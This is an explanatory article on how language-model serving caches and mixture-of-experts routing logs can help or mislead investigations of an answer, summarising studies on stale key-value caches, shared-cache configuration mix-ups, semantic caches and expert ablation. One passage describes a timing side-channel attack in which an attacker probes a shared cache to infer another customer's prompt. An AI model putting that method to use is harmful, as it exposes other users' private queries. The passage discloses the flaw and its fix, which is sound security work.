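Li prefers to leave the old cache unchanged and append a line that gives the new value and states that this value overrides the earlier one. With this line, Qwen3-8B got all eight test tasks right. An instruction to disregard the earlier conclusion and re-evaluate worked less well, giving the safe action a probability of 0.81 instead of about 1.0. The appended line also helps anyone who inspects the log, because both the old value and the correction remain in the text.

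### Later tests and an objection

Li, who works at the company Pine AI, is the preprint's sole author and acknowledges using AI tools in the research. The code is public, but nobody seems to have published an exact replication. Three later papers test closely related claims.

Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, edited facts in prompts of about 5,000 tokens. In one type of test, the edit changed the answer itself, and in the other it changed an alias that determined which row of an unchanged lookup table contained the answer. For example, changing the alias from A to B changes the answer from 4471 to 8730. With a stale cache, the models they checked failed on at least 98.8 per cent of edits.

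Mao and colleagues always refreshed the edited words plus 32 later positions. This restored at least 98 per cent of the model's preference for the new answer when the edit had changed the answer itself, whichever later positions they chose. When the edit had changed the alias, refreshing random later positions restored only 0.4 to 8 per cent. This agrees with Li's finding that refreshing a fact has little effect if the model has to derive something from it.

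Mao and colleagues' objection concerns the few important positions. Like Li, they ranked later positions by the effect of copying them from a correct cache. Copying the top eight restored 92 to 97 per cent of the preference, but recomputing the same eight inside the old cache restored only 1 to 21 per cent. In two of the three models, recomputing 32 delimiter tokens, such as punctuation, did little better than recomputing random tokens. A copied vector brings information from the correct cache, while a recomputed vector depends on the outdated vectors around it.

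Correct information at Li's eight positions can therefore change the answer, but this does not show that the model worked out the answer there. Recomputing the 32 tokens directly after the edit restored 94 to 101 per cent, because those tokens included the lookup table. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens further on, the same method restored at most 9 per cent.

Deleted text can also keep affecting an answer. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, gave models two values with the same label, deleted one and asked for a list of the values. When they removed the deleted text's vectors and corrected the positions of the remaining vectors without recomputing them, Qwen3-8B answered none of 96 questions correctly, but it got 99 per cent right after full recomputation. The much larger Qwen3-235B still got 69 per cent right without recomputation.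 The test does not show whether the cache held a stored conclusion or a copy of the deleted value, but either way the value was still in the cache after it was deleted from the text.

Most edits matter much less. When Yu, Zhu and colleagues deleted a passage irrelevant to the question, skipping recomputation lowered accuracy by only about two points, from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent in one model and from 57.0 to 54.7 in another. Ou and Lentz studied coding agents that replaced old tool outputs with placeholders. Using the outdated vectors left the model's preferred next token unchanged at 98.3 per cent of positions, and the first differences mostly occurred where its two best candidates had almost equal scores. A stale cache is therefore a serious problem mainly when the answer depends on the changed fact, which is also when somebody is most likely to inspect the log.

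### What a log of the text can get wrong

Suppose the shop's software refreshes only the order status. The log then contains the cancellation rule, the status "shipped" and the answer "Yes, you can cancel." A reader would probably conclude that the model misapplied the rule, and an engineer might spend a day rewriting it. The real cause, the old status "pending", no longer appears in the logged prompt.

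The log could expose the fault by recording which version of the prompt the software used to compute each group of vectors. Here is an invented example:

| Tokens | Current text | Vectors computed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Instructions | version 1 (same text in both versions) |
| 41–42 | Status: "shipped" | version 2 |
| 43–958 | Rule, tools and customer's message | version 1, with the status "pending" |

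The record in the last row reveals the problem and takes up only a few bytes. A service that recomputes everything after a change doesn't need this record, but one that reuses more of its cache does. *Request Order Matters* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same prompt could get different answers depending on which requests the system had processed before it.

The field's current value can be misleading even when the cache is correct. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models complete histories in which a value changed several times, and asked for the latest one. In one set of tests, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were older values. A log that kept only the current value would omit the older values that the model gave as answers.

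### How much space the vectors take

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. The model assumed earlier for order 4417 has 32 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, its cache takes up

2 · 32 · 1,024 · 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The vectors for the shop's 1,276-token prompt therefore take up about 167 megabytes. Hao AI Lab, in its course notes, also puts the vectors at up to hundreds of megabytes per request.

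Agents use much longer prompts. Ou and Lentz cite data on 4,764 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, in which the median context was about 62,000 tokens per request and the median session had 38 requests. The cached states of a 62,000-token prompt would take 8.1 gigabytes, while its text would take about 250 kilobytes at four characters per token. Saving a full copy of the states for each of 38 such requests would take about 309 gigabytes. Storing only new or changed vectors would take much less, but any edit near the start of the prompt can change most of the vectors after it.

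Companies store some of these vectors temporarily because recomputing them costs 10 to 100 times as much as storing them, according to Hao AI Lab. Keeping them for years in case a customer complains is harder to justify, because an engineer with the exact text, the model and its settings can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. If the cache contained vectors from several versions of the prompt, the engineer also needs those versions and a record like the one in the table above.

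### Why stored vectors still need experiments

A complete copy of the cache is a long list of unlabelled numbers. An engineer can train a linear probe to detect a particular fact in it, such as the order status, but this takes many examples with known answers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the models answered some questions with an old value, yet on those questions probes gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen and 82.2 per cent in Llama.

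To find the cause of such errors, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of failed runs with the corresponding parts of matched successful runs. Replacing the keys of the old values closed 49 per cent of the gap in the scores that determine the choice between the current and the old value, while replacing the keys of the current value widened it by 21 per cent. The errors therefore seem to come from old values attracting too much attention, which could not have been inferred from the probe results.

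Li similarly found that a feature can reveal a conclusion without doing much to cause it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into many separate features, produced one feature that distinguished the two conclusions perfectly. Setting this feature to its value from the opposite case changed almost nothing, while changing the 30 best features together recovered 0.54 of the decision.

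These experiments require the model's weights and a comparison run that differs in the relevant fact. Li could construct one because the prompt was designed around a single deciding field. Someone who had eight gigabytes of stored vectors and was investigating a real complaint would first have to guess which fact to change. The answer could then depend on whether the investigator copied the vectors or recomputed them, as it did for Mao and colleagues.

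## What a cache-hit record leaves out

One field in the shop's trace recorded that the model had reused cached vectors for 1,180 prompt tokens. How much we can learn about an answer from this number depends on the kind of cache.

| Cache | What it stores | When there is a hit | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local prefix cache | Key and value vectors, on one machine | The prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one | Processes the rest of the prompt and writes an answer |
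| Shared cache | Key and value vectors, for many machines | The prompt's beginning produces the same lookup key | Processes the rest of the prompt and writes an answer |
| Answer cache | Whole answers | The question resembles an earlier one | Nothing |

### When the cache holds the answer

An answer cache, often called a semantic cache, compares vectors as a retriever does, but it looks for the most similar stored question. If the similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.97, the software returns the stored answer without calling the model.

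A log entry with the stored question and answer, the similarity and the threshold almost completely explains an output served from the cache. The output is the stored answer, and anyone with the cache's contents can work out whether a differently worded question would also have been a hit. The entry does not explain why the model first gave that answer, so an investigator also needs the log of the earlier request.

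The stored answer may be wrong even when the questions match perfectly. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of two people who both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps when the stored answer is, incorrectly, the Matterhorn. More often, a small change in the question changes the correct answer but barely changes the question's vector. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that with a threshold of 0.70, about 10 per cent of hits on pairs of similar questions from Quora would return an answer that did not fit.

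Some newer caches replace the fixed threshold with a changing rule. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) sort questions into 48 bins by the estimated risk of a wrong answer. Every 100 decisions, their program updates how many bins it may answer from the cache. It also sends a random share of the eligible questions to the model to check whether the stored answers would have been right. The program kept wrong answers within the permitted share in all 15 tests, while a fixed threshold of 0.97 produced up to ten times that share.

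The changing rule makes a single decision harder to reconstruct. The same question might get a stored answer at ten o'clock and a new one at eleven, so the log must also include the question's bin, the number of open bins and the result of the random draw. The random checks estimate how often the cache is wrong, but they don't show whether it was wrong for a particular customer.

### Reusing a prefix on one machine

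vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, divides each prompt into blocks and computes a hash for each one. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the hash depends on the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and any other values needed to make the block unique. These can include the identity of an adapter, which is a small set of trained changes to a model's weights. With adapters, a company can run several specialised versions of one model without storing each in full. Another such value is the salt, a string that customers add to their requests so that only requests with the same string share cached blocks.

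According to vLLM, this reuse does not change the model's output. If so, the hit count does not help explain the answer, because the model would have produced the same text without the cache.

### How a shared cache loses the configuration

A shared cache lets one server use vectors that another has computed. *LMCache* (2025) describes a program that does this, exchanging vectors with the serving software through a separate piece of code called a connector. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) reports that important information is lost at the connector.

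Suppose the shop is testing two adapters, A and B, with the same prompt:

1. Server 1 processes the prompt with adapter A and stores the vectors under a key made from the tokens and the model's name.
2. Server 2 receives the same prompt for adapter B and computes the same key, because the key does not include the adapter.
3. Server 2 loads A's vectors and writes the answer with B's weights. No error message appears.

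Each server's local cache would have kept the adapters' entries separate. Song and colleagues read the source code of three vLLM connectors and found that the keys of all three omit the adapter, the version of the weights, their numerical precision and the salt. The connectors were developed independently, so the researchers attribute the problem to the common practice of making keys from tokens rather than to one programmer's mistake. A deployment guide for one shared store tells operators to switch to a separate storage area whenever the weights or adapters change, so at least some developers know about the problem.

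The researchers then ran two of the three connectors, as well as SGLang, another serving program with its own shared cache. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in more than 160 configurations. In each test, one server filled the store and a differently configured server requested the same tokens. The table compares the second server's accuracy with and without the shared store:

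| Difference between the servers | Task | Without the store | With the other server's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Sentiment of 100 short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Weight version, 0.5-billion model | Sentiment of 300 reviews | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version, 32-billion model | Sentiment of 300 reviews | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Weight precision, 7-billion model | Sentiment of 200 reviews | 97.0% | 97.0% |
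| Number format of the cache (SGLang) | Reasoning | 94% | 0% |

The fall to 64 per cent comes from an extreme case that the researchers created by training two adapters to give opposite labels. Ordinary differences may do much less harm. When an instruction-tuned model loaded vectors from the base model it was built on, 18 of 20 prompts received the wrong vectors, yet accuracy stayed at 94 per cent. A difference in weight precision changed the wording of 34 out of 40 outputs and the facts in a few, but did not significantly lower accuracy on any test.

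To check that the foreign vectors caused the errors, Song and colleagues varied how much of the prompt these vectors covered. Accuracy was 92 per cent with no foreign vectors and 76 per cent when they covered 33 of 220 tokens. Covering more tokens made little further difference. The cache may therefore have caused an error even when few tokens were loaded from it.

It is not known how often this happens in practice, and Song and colleagues could not calculate a rate because existing production traces do not record the configuration. In artificial workloads, between 1.5 and 83.5 per cent of requests received vectors from the wrong configuration, depending mainly on how often servers had to consult the shared store. The risk is greatest during an update. When a new server started with an empty local cache and the old version had filled the shared store, all 100 test requests received outdated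 vectors.

The missing salt can let an attacker learn what another customer asked. It doesn't change the answer, because the salt doesn't affect the shared vectors. The attacker sends candidate prompts and measures how quickly the first token arrives, since a fast reply suggests that the prompt is already in the store. With 100 candidates, this method identified the victim's prompt 93 per cent of the time. SGLang 0.5.20 includes the salt in its key, but version 0.5.8 does not.

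### What an investigator would find

Suppose a customer complains about an answer that server 2 generated with A's vectors. The log contains the prompt, the name of adapter B, the answer and a count of cached tokens. An investigator who runs the request again with an empty cache would probably get a different answer and might attribute the difference to chance.

The cache's own records would help little. LMCache's *Metrics Reference* lists counts of tokens requested, found and stored, along with hit rates, timings and storage use, but none of these identifies the configuration that computed the vectors. vLLM similarly counts prefix-cache queries and hits. Many of these figures are totals over all requests, so they can't be matched to a single answer.

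Song and colleagues relied on need_to_load, a counter of the tokens whose vectors a server loads from the store. This count was enough to confirm a mix-up in their tests because they had filled the store themselves and knew which configuration had computed its contents. Someone investigating a real complaint would not know that.

A sufficient record would describe both the request and the origin of the vectors it loaded. Here is an invented example:

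| Field | This request | Loaded vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Request and time | 7731, at 14:02 | 7718, at 13:40 |
| Server and software version | Server 2, release 5 | Server 1, release 5 |
| Tokens covered | 1–1,280 | 1–1,152 |
| Hash of the prompt text up to token 1,152 | c41b | c41b |
| Hash of the model's weights | 9f3c | 9f3c |
| Hash of the adapter | 77a0 (B) | 12de (A) |
| Precision of the weights | bfloat16 | bfloat16 |
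| Number format of the cache | bfloat16 | bfloat16 |
| Salt group | shop | shop |

The adapter row shows the fault. If a prompt's vectors come from several earlier requests, the log needs one such entry for each group of blocks.

### Repairing the key

Song and colleagues propose a rule for shared caches, which they call the KV provenance contract. For tokens x and two configurations c₁ and c₂, it has two parts:

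if KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

if c₁ and c₂ may not share, then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

KV stands for the vectors a server computes, and Key for the key under which it stores them. To follow the rule, the researchers' software hashes the configuration and adds the hash to the key, both when storing vectors and when looking them up.

Two servers may give the same adapter different internal numbers, which would needlessly prevent them from sharing cached vectors. Names can cause the opposite error, letting different adapters share vectors. SGLang 0.5.20 identifies an adapter by its name and file path, so when the researchers replaced the file's contents, the new adapter received the old one's vectors. For SGLang, they therefore hash the adapter's contents. They also record the number format a server actually chose, because a setting of "auto" can lead to different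 formats on different machines. A log used to investigate answers needs the same precautions.

The researchers check the rule by keeping the tokens fixed and changing one property from c to c′. The check reports an omission if

KV(x, c) ≠ KV(x, c′) and Key(x, c) = Key(x, c′)

The salt does not change the vectors, so the check instead tests whether the two requests are allowed to share them. With the original key, the check reported all five properties that the researchers varied as omissions. With the repaired key, it reported only a position setting that they had deliberately left out. The check can find omissions only among properties that someone has listed.

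The repair stopped every unsafe reuse the researchers had identified and still allowed servers with the same configuration to share. It changed the time to the first token by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs. The main drawback is the extra storage, because each configuration needs its own copy. With four configurations, one test store grew from 214 to 856 megabytes. When the store was too small for all the copies, the time to the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and requests served per second fell from 42 to 15. All the tests ran on single machines with particular software versions, so the figures may differ for large services or later releases.

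A repaired key prevents the system from loading the wrong vectors, but it contains a hash of the configuration, and nobody can recover the adapter's name from that hash unless the company has also stored the original fields.

### Using an older model's cache on purpose

Reusing vectors after an update could save a lot of computation, so some researchers are investigating when it is safe. In November 2026, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave updated models the caches of their predecessors. Their main test hides many pairs of words in a long text and asks for the partner of one of them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 192 questions for each length:

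| Updated model | Own cache, 4,000 tokens | Old model's cache, 4,000 tokens | Own cache, 32,000 tokens | Old model's cache, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 25.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 13.0 |

The old cache helped Flash-0731 on average because the earlier Flash model was better at this task. At 32,000 tokens, it corrected 24 wrong answers, but it also made 13 of the 49 right ones wrong. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the old cache lowered the score from 61.7 to 54.7. In one case, the model had correctly answered that a father died in Washington, but with the old cache it answered St. Louis, which the text associated with his son. Some changes in wording are unrelated to the update, since reloading Flash-0731's own saved cache reproduced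 only 84 of 100 answers exactly on this dataset.

Tao and colleagues also gave Flash's cache to Flash-Base, the version of the model before instruction training. Flash-Base usually repeated the question and got none right with its own cache, but answered 82 per cent correctly at 4,000 tokens with Flash's. The prompt and the weights were the same in both runs, so a log of only those two would not explain the difference. The cached text included an instruction to return only the requested word, and the cached vectors probably carried Flash's processing of that instruction as well as the word pairs.

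### Selected entries as reasons

These DeepSeek models compress their caches, and at certain layers a component called the indexer selects up to 512 compressed entries for attention. A log of the selections would look like a list of the passages the model used.

Tao and colleagues compared the selections for four questions at each of four lengths. Flash-Base had answered all of these questions wrongly with its own cache and correctly with Flash's. The two runs shared 81.7 per cent of their selected entries at 4,000 tokens and 55.4 per cent at 32,000. The researchers conclude that a model can find the right answer despite large changes in what the indexer selects.

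This evidence is weak because it comes only from questions where the answer changed from wrong to right, and the new selection may have helped correct it. A better test would compare selections when both runs are right. Flash-0731 kept most of its correct answers with the old cache, but that evidence concerns scores, not selections. The right word's lead over the next-highest-scoring word typically shrank, though usually not by enough to change the answer.

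There are two stronger objections to treating the selected entries as reasons for an answer. First, an entry's number identifies a place in the prompt, but the vectors at that place differed between the two runs, so identical selections could have supplied different information. Second, the selection of an entry does not show that it influenced the answer, just as the presence of a passage in a prompt does not show that the passage did.

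Information from the cache can also reach a layer indirectly, through earlier layers. At layer 37 of Flash-0731, replacing that layer's own cache with the old one changed the attention output by 0.019 on the researchers' scale. Replacing the incoming state, which earlier layers had computed with the old cache, changed it by 0.473. A complete log of the entries and vectors used at layer 37 would therefore miss most of the cache's effect there.

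## Recorded expert choices in mixture-of-experts models

The indexer in DeepSeek's models selects which cached entries a layer attends to. The router in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model similarly selects which experts process each token. Software can record these choices exactly and in little space, and several recent experiments have tested how much they reveal about an output.

### What a routing log contains

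Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write out the calculation for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers of 128 experts each. For a token with internal state x, each layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a trained matrix to get one score per expert: s = xW_r.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The mask I has I_i = 1 for a chosen expert and 0 for the others.
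3. It turns the chosen experts' scores into weights that add up to 1: g_i = I_i exp(s_i) / Σ_j I_j exp(s_j).
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer outputs the weighted sum y = Σ g_i E_i(x).

A routing log lists which experts the router chose for each token and layer, and sometimes their weights. How to read the weights depends on the model. In the formula that Engmann and colleagues use for OLMoE, the router calculates weights over all 64 experts before it selects eight, so the logged weights add up to less than 1. Qwen3's formula rescales the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1. In the shop's invented log, experts 7 and 41 had weights of 0.31 and 0.22. If those were the only two chosen, Qwen3's formula would give 0.58 and 0.42 for the same scores. An expert's contribution also depends on the size of its output, which the layer multiplies by the weight.

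With two bytes per expert number, a log for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up

2 · 48 · 8 = 768 bytes per token

For the 1,276-token prompt about order 4417, the log of expert choices takes up about 1 megabyte. The same model's cached keys and values take up 125 megabytes, 128 times as much. The expert numbers are all below 128 and fit into a single byte each, so the log could be half as large. Long agent runs need more space. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, puts the log at roughly 60 megabytes for 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers, using four bytes per number.

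When a request reuses cached vectors, the router does not run for the corresponding tokens, so Ma and colleagues store the expert numbers beside the vectors. Rerunning the router to fill the gap in the log would be less reliable, because it might select different experts from those that helped produce the vectors.

### Why a rerun may select different experts

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A busy server processes requests in batches and may use different low-level routines for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different router scores at different times.

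A small difference in a score has a large effect when two experts are almost tied for the last place. RadixArk gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another. These scores are invented:

| Expert | Score in the first run | Score in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1000 | 3.1000 |
| 7 | 2.4001 | 2.3999 |
| 8 | 2.4000 | 2.4000 |

If the layer uses two experts, a change of 0.0002 replaces expert 7, which had a third of the total weight, with expert 8.

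Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with SGLang and then processed the same tokens with Megatron. The two programs chose different experts in about 10 per cent of selections, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average difference was about eleven times as large in layer 36 as in the first layer, probably because an early change alters the input of every later router. Digits and mathematical symbols had the largest differences.

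These figures compare two programs. Ma and colleagues note that results also vary between runs of a single program, but they did not measure how much the expert choices change. Repeating a request with the same text, model and settings may still produce a different routing log.

Most of the changed expert choices had little effect on the model's predictions. The two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for only about three tokens in 10,000. So two routing logs can differ at almost every token even when the model would have written nearly the same text.

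### Replaying the recorded choices

Even these small differences can cause problems in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model's weights. If the second program selects a different expert, it may adjust one that had no part in the answer. Ma and colleagues introduced a method called Rollout Routing Replay in October 2025 to prevent this:

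1. While the first program generates an answer, it records the mask I_infer for every token and layer.
2. The training program processes the same tokens and calculates its own router scores, s_train.
3. It uses the recorded mask in place of its own selection.
4. It calculates new weights for the recorded experts from its own scores: g_replay,i = I_infer,i exp(s_train,i) / Σ_j I_infer,j exp(s_train,j).
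5. It combines the experts' outputs for its own input: y_replay = Σ g_replay,i E_i(x_train).

In the example above, the training program would use experts 2 and 7 even though expert 8 now has a higher score than expert 7.

Replay roughly halved the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two programs' probabilities differ, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. For Qwen3-8B, a model without experts, the divergence was 0.00064. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested replay on the same MoE model in April 2026 and found that it reduced the mismatch in log probabilities by about 38 per cent. It added 1.9 per cent to the time for each training step in their software and 32 per cent in another program.

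How much replay helps training seems to depend on the set-up. Several of Ma and colleagues' training runs collapsed without replay, and none did with it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, runs with and without replay earned similar rewards. RadixArk expects replay to have only a limited effect when generation and training run at the same time, because the programs then differ for many other reasons. It left replay off in its main demonstration.

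Someone investigating an answer could use the same method to repeat the run with the same expert choices. This would remove one source of variation, but small differences would remain because the inputs, scores, weights and expert outputs would still come from the new run. Replay is less suitable for measuring the effect of changing a passage. A different passage would normally lead to different experts, and fixing the choices would block that part of its effect.

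### Removing one expert at a time

Replaying a choice does not require anyone to know what the expert does or whether it mattered. Engmann and colleagues studied whether recorded statistics can identify the experts that matter. Engineers often delete experts to make a model smaller, and many of them pick the experts to delete by statistics like these:

- how often the router chose the expert
- its average weight when chosen
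- the average size of its activations, which are the numbers it computes
- how much those activations varied.

A routing log with weights is enough to calculate the first two, while the others require the activations themselves.

To test a statistic, Engmann and colleagues took a position in a Wikipedia text and looked at the experts that the router had chosen there. They set the output of the expert with the highest value of the statistic to zero and measured the change in the loss:

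ΔL_i = L without expert i − L, where L = −log p(next token)

They then did the same with the chosen expert that had the lowest value, and subtracted the second change from the first. If the statistic identified important experts, this difference would be reliably above zero. They repeated the test at 200 positions for each of four statistics, in five layers of three models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

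None of the 60 tests gave a reliable positive result. A result counted as reliable only if it passed two significance tests, with a threshold adjusted for the 20 comparisons in each model. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, stayed below 0.23. For each statistic, it was positive in some layers and negative in others.

The researchers also ranked the chosen experts by their weight for the particular token. They treat this as a control, but it is the more relevant test for someone investigating an answer, because a routing log records these weights. Only one of the 15 results was significant, in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect size was 0.231 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37). If the differences followed a bell curve, removing the highest-weighted expert would do more harm than removing the lowest-weighted one in about 59 per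 cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so even in this layer the weights are a poor guide to a single token.

This result differs less from the 60 others than the paper's summary suggests. For the variation of activations in Qwen's last layer, the confidence interval was 0.08 to 0.36, almost the same as the control's. Engmann and colleagues treated the Qwen result as noise because it passed only one of the two significance tests, but a weak relationship may exist there too.

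### Why most removals do little harm

Much of the difficulty comes from redundancy. In another experiment on OLMoE, the researchers removed several of a token's eight experts together, starting with the highest weight. They averaged the results over 500 positions for each combination of layer and number of experts:

| Layer | Experts removed | Average rise in loss | Equivalent fall in the next token's probability |
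|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers between 0 and 9 | 7 of 8 | less than 0.083 | less than 8% |
| 15 (last) | 2 of 8 | 0.155 | 14% |
| 15 (last) | 7 of 8 | 0.431 | 35% |

A mixture-of-experts layer adds its output to the token's state, so most of the state remains even when the layer contributes very little. Removing one expert changed the state by 0.004 on average in OLMoE's first layer and by 0.170 in its last. The change grew similarly across Qwen's layers, but Qwen's late layers did not become similarly sensitive to removal, so the size of the change cannot fully explain that sensitivity.

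Removing every copy of a redundant passage can reveal an effect that removing one copy misses. In OLMoE's early layers, even removing seven experts at once had little average effect. However, the experiment changed only one layer at a time, and later layers may have compensated for the loss. An average can also hide a few tokens for which one expert is essential.

The redundancy also explains how engineers can delete experts successfully with a statistic that does not identify the important ones, since the choice of statistic matters little if almost any selection is harmless. Engmann and colleagues tested the removal of one expert at one position, whereas pruning removes experts from the whole model and usually includes further training, so they do not claim that pruning fails.

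With 200 positions per test, the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects may not be zero. All three models are highly redundant and use between 6.7 and 12.5 per cent of their experts for each token. The statistics might work better in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. The tests also measured next-word prediction on an encyclopedia article rather than an assistant's answers, which limits their use for investigating an assistant.

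### A model with more readable experts

Removing a single expert can have a large effect in a model with a different design. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) studied small transformers with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one direction in the token's state and adds a multiple of one output direction. The router represents the token and the experts as vectors in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

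To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak calculated which words its output direction makes more likely. One expert in the last layer favours "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another, two layers below, favours European capitals. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the experts as having a single meaning by construction, but their inspection supports this for only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts and found moderately mixed meanings in 65 per cent.

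In one test, the prompt was "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Setting the highest-weighted expert in layer 6 to zero lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. In another, the researchers stopped the router from selecting one labelled expert, which lets the next-best expert take its place:

| Words the expert favours | Change in their probability |
|---|---|
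| Time | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Connecting words, such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

The last two experts had almost no effect because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts. A routing log would have helped here because it can rule out an expert's direct contribution. An expert that the router did not choose for a token did not contribute to the layer's output at that position, whatever its label.

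Blocking a randomly selected expert had no effect, but this is a weak comparison. A layer uses only about a dozen of its 1,024 experts for each token, so a random one is unlikely to be in use. A better control would block another expert that the router had chosen for the same prompt. The "brain" example also shows the largest effect in its series, so it isn't typical.

These results are compatible with the audit by Engmann and colleagues. Ternovtsii and Bilak show that some experts have a strong effect on some prompts, but they did not test whether an expert's logged weight predicts how much removing it matters compared with removing the other chosen experts. Their design may also reduce redundancy by giving each expert a narrow task. They do not claim that the findings apply to much larger models or to ordinary experts.

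Replacing the output direction of the expert for places reduced the probability of place names by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on the control prompts. Ordinary routers allowed similar control over the output, so the main advantage of the geometric router is that people can use the experts' positions to find the relevant ones without first running many test prompts.

### What experts in ordinary models respond to

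If each expert specialized in a subject such as medicine or programming, as the word "expert" suggests, a reader could learn a good deal from a log entry naming expert 41. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether experts specialize in this way in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the internal states of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE into features, such as one that is active on the names of spices. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and a program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If every expert had one subject, its 20 features should all belong to one group. If features were assigned at random to groups of equal size, each expert's 20 features would occupy about 16.6 groups on average. The measured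 averages were 11.3 groups per expert in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

One expert responds to both programming directives in C and "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. Training also encourages the router to spread tokens evenly, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

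The reference score of one is a strict standard, because a real specialist in medicine could have features in several groups, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. The random reference value assumes groups of equal size, and unequal groups would lower it. The experts may therefore be more or less specialised than the comparison suggests, but the mixed examples make it unlikely that most of them have a single subject.

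RouterInterp also produces a written explanation for each expert. It selects 45 features and, for each one, collects passages in which the feature was active, some where the token went to the expert and some where it went elsewhere. A language model compares the two groups and describes when the router selects the expert. A second language model then uses this description to predict the router's choices on new passages.

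The next table gives average F1 scores for gpt-oss-20b. F1 combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted.

| Source of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicting "selected" every time | 0.26 |
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 |
| Explanation based on frequent pairs of tokens | 0.42 |
| Explanation based on whole passages | 0.42 |
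| Explanation based on features | 0.49 |

For OLMoE, the score was 0.60 with features and 0.34 with the token list. This gap overstates the value of the features, because a program applied the token list directly, without a language model to write or interpret a description. On gpt-oss-20b, the score with features was about 0.07 higher than with other explanations written by a language model.

A score of 0.49 is well above the simplest baseline, but too low to rely on a single entry. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, 47 per cent of the selections predicted from the descriptions were correct, and these predictions included 64 per cent of the actual selections. Lasy and colleagues found that the results also depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal state.

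Even a description with a perfect score would predict only when the router selects an expert, not what the expert does to the token or how the answer would change without that expert.

### Reading the state of reasoning from many choices

A single expert's name carries little information, but the pattern across many experts may be more informative. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, tested whether this pattern indicates how a model's reasoning is going. They worked mainly with gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, with up to 64 attempts at each of 120 questions.

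The first part, called J64, turns the model's hidden states into 64 readings. It uses directions in those states that correspond to words the model could later write, and groups similar directions into families such as caution, arithmetic and constraint. The reading for caution can be high without the model writing "caution". In one 23,000-token attempt, the model wrote none of the related words for 31 of the 64 families, although the readings kept changing.

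The second part, R64, estimates these readings from the routing log alone:

1. For three layers, it adds up each expert's weights over the whole attempt and divides by the number of tokens.
2. It adds one number per layer for how evenly the router spread its weights. For gpt-oss-20b, with 32 experts per layer, this gives 3 · 32 + 3 = 99 numbers.
3. A linear formula, fitted on other questions, converts the 99 numbers into estimates of the 64 readings.

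The median correlation between the estimates and the readings was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model and its setting for reasoning effort. When the researchers paired readings with routing from different attempts, the correlation fell to about zero. The software already produces the routing data while generating text, and capturing the weights added 0.07 milliseconds to the 38.4 milliseconds each token took.

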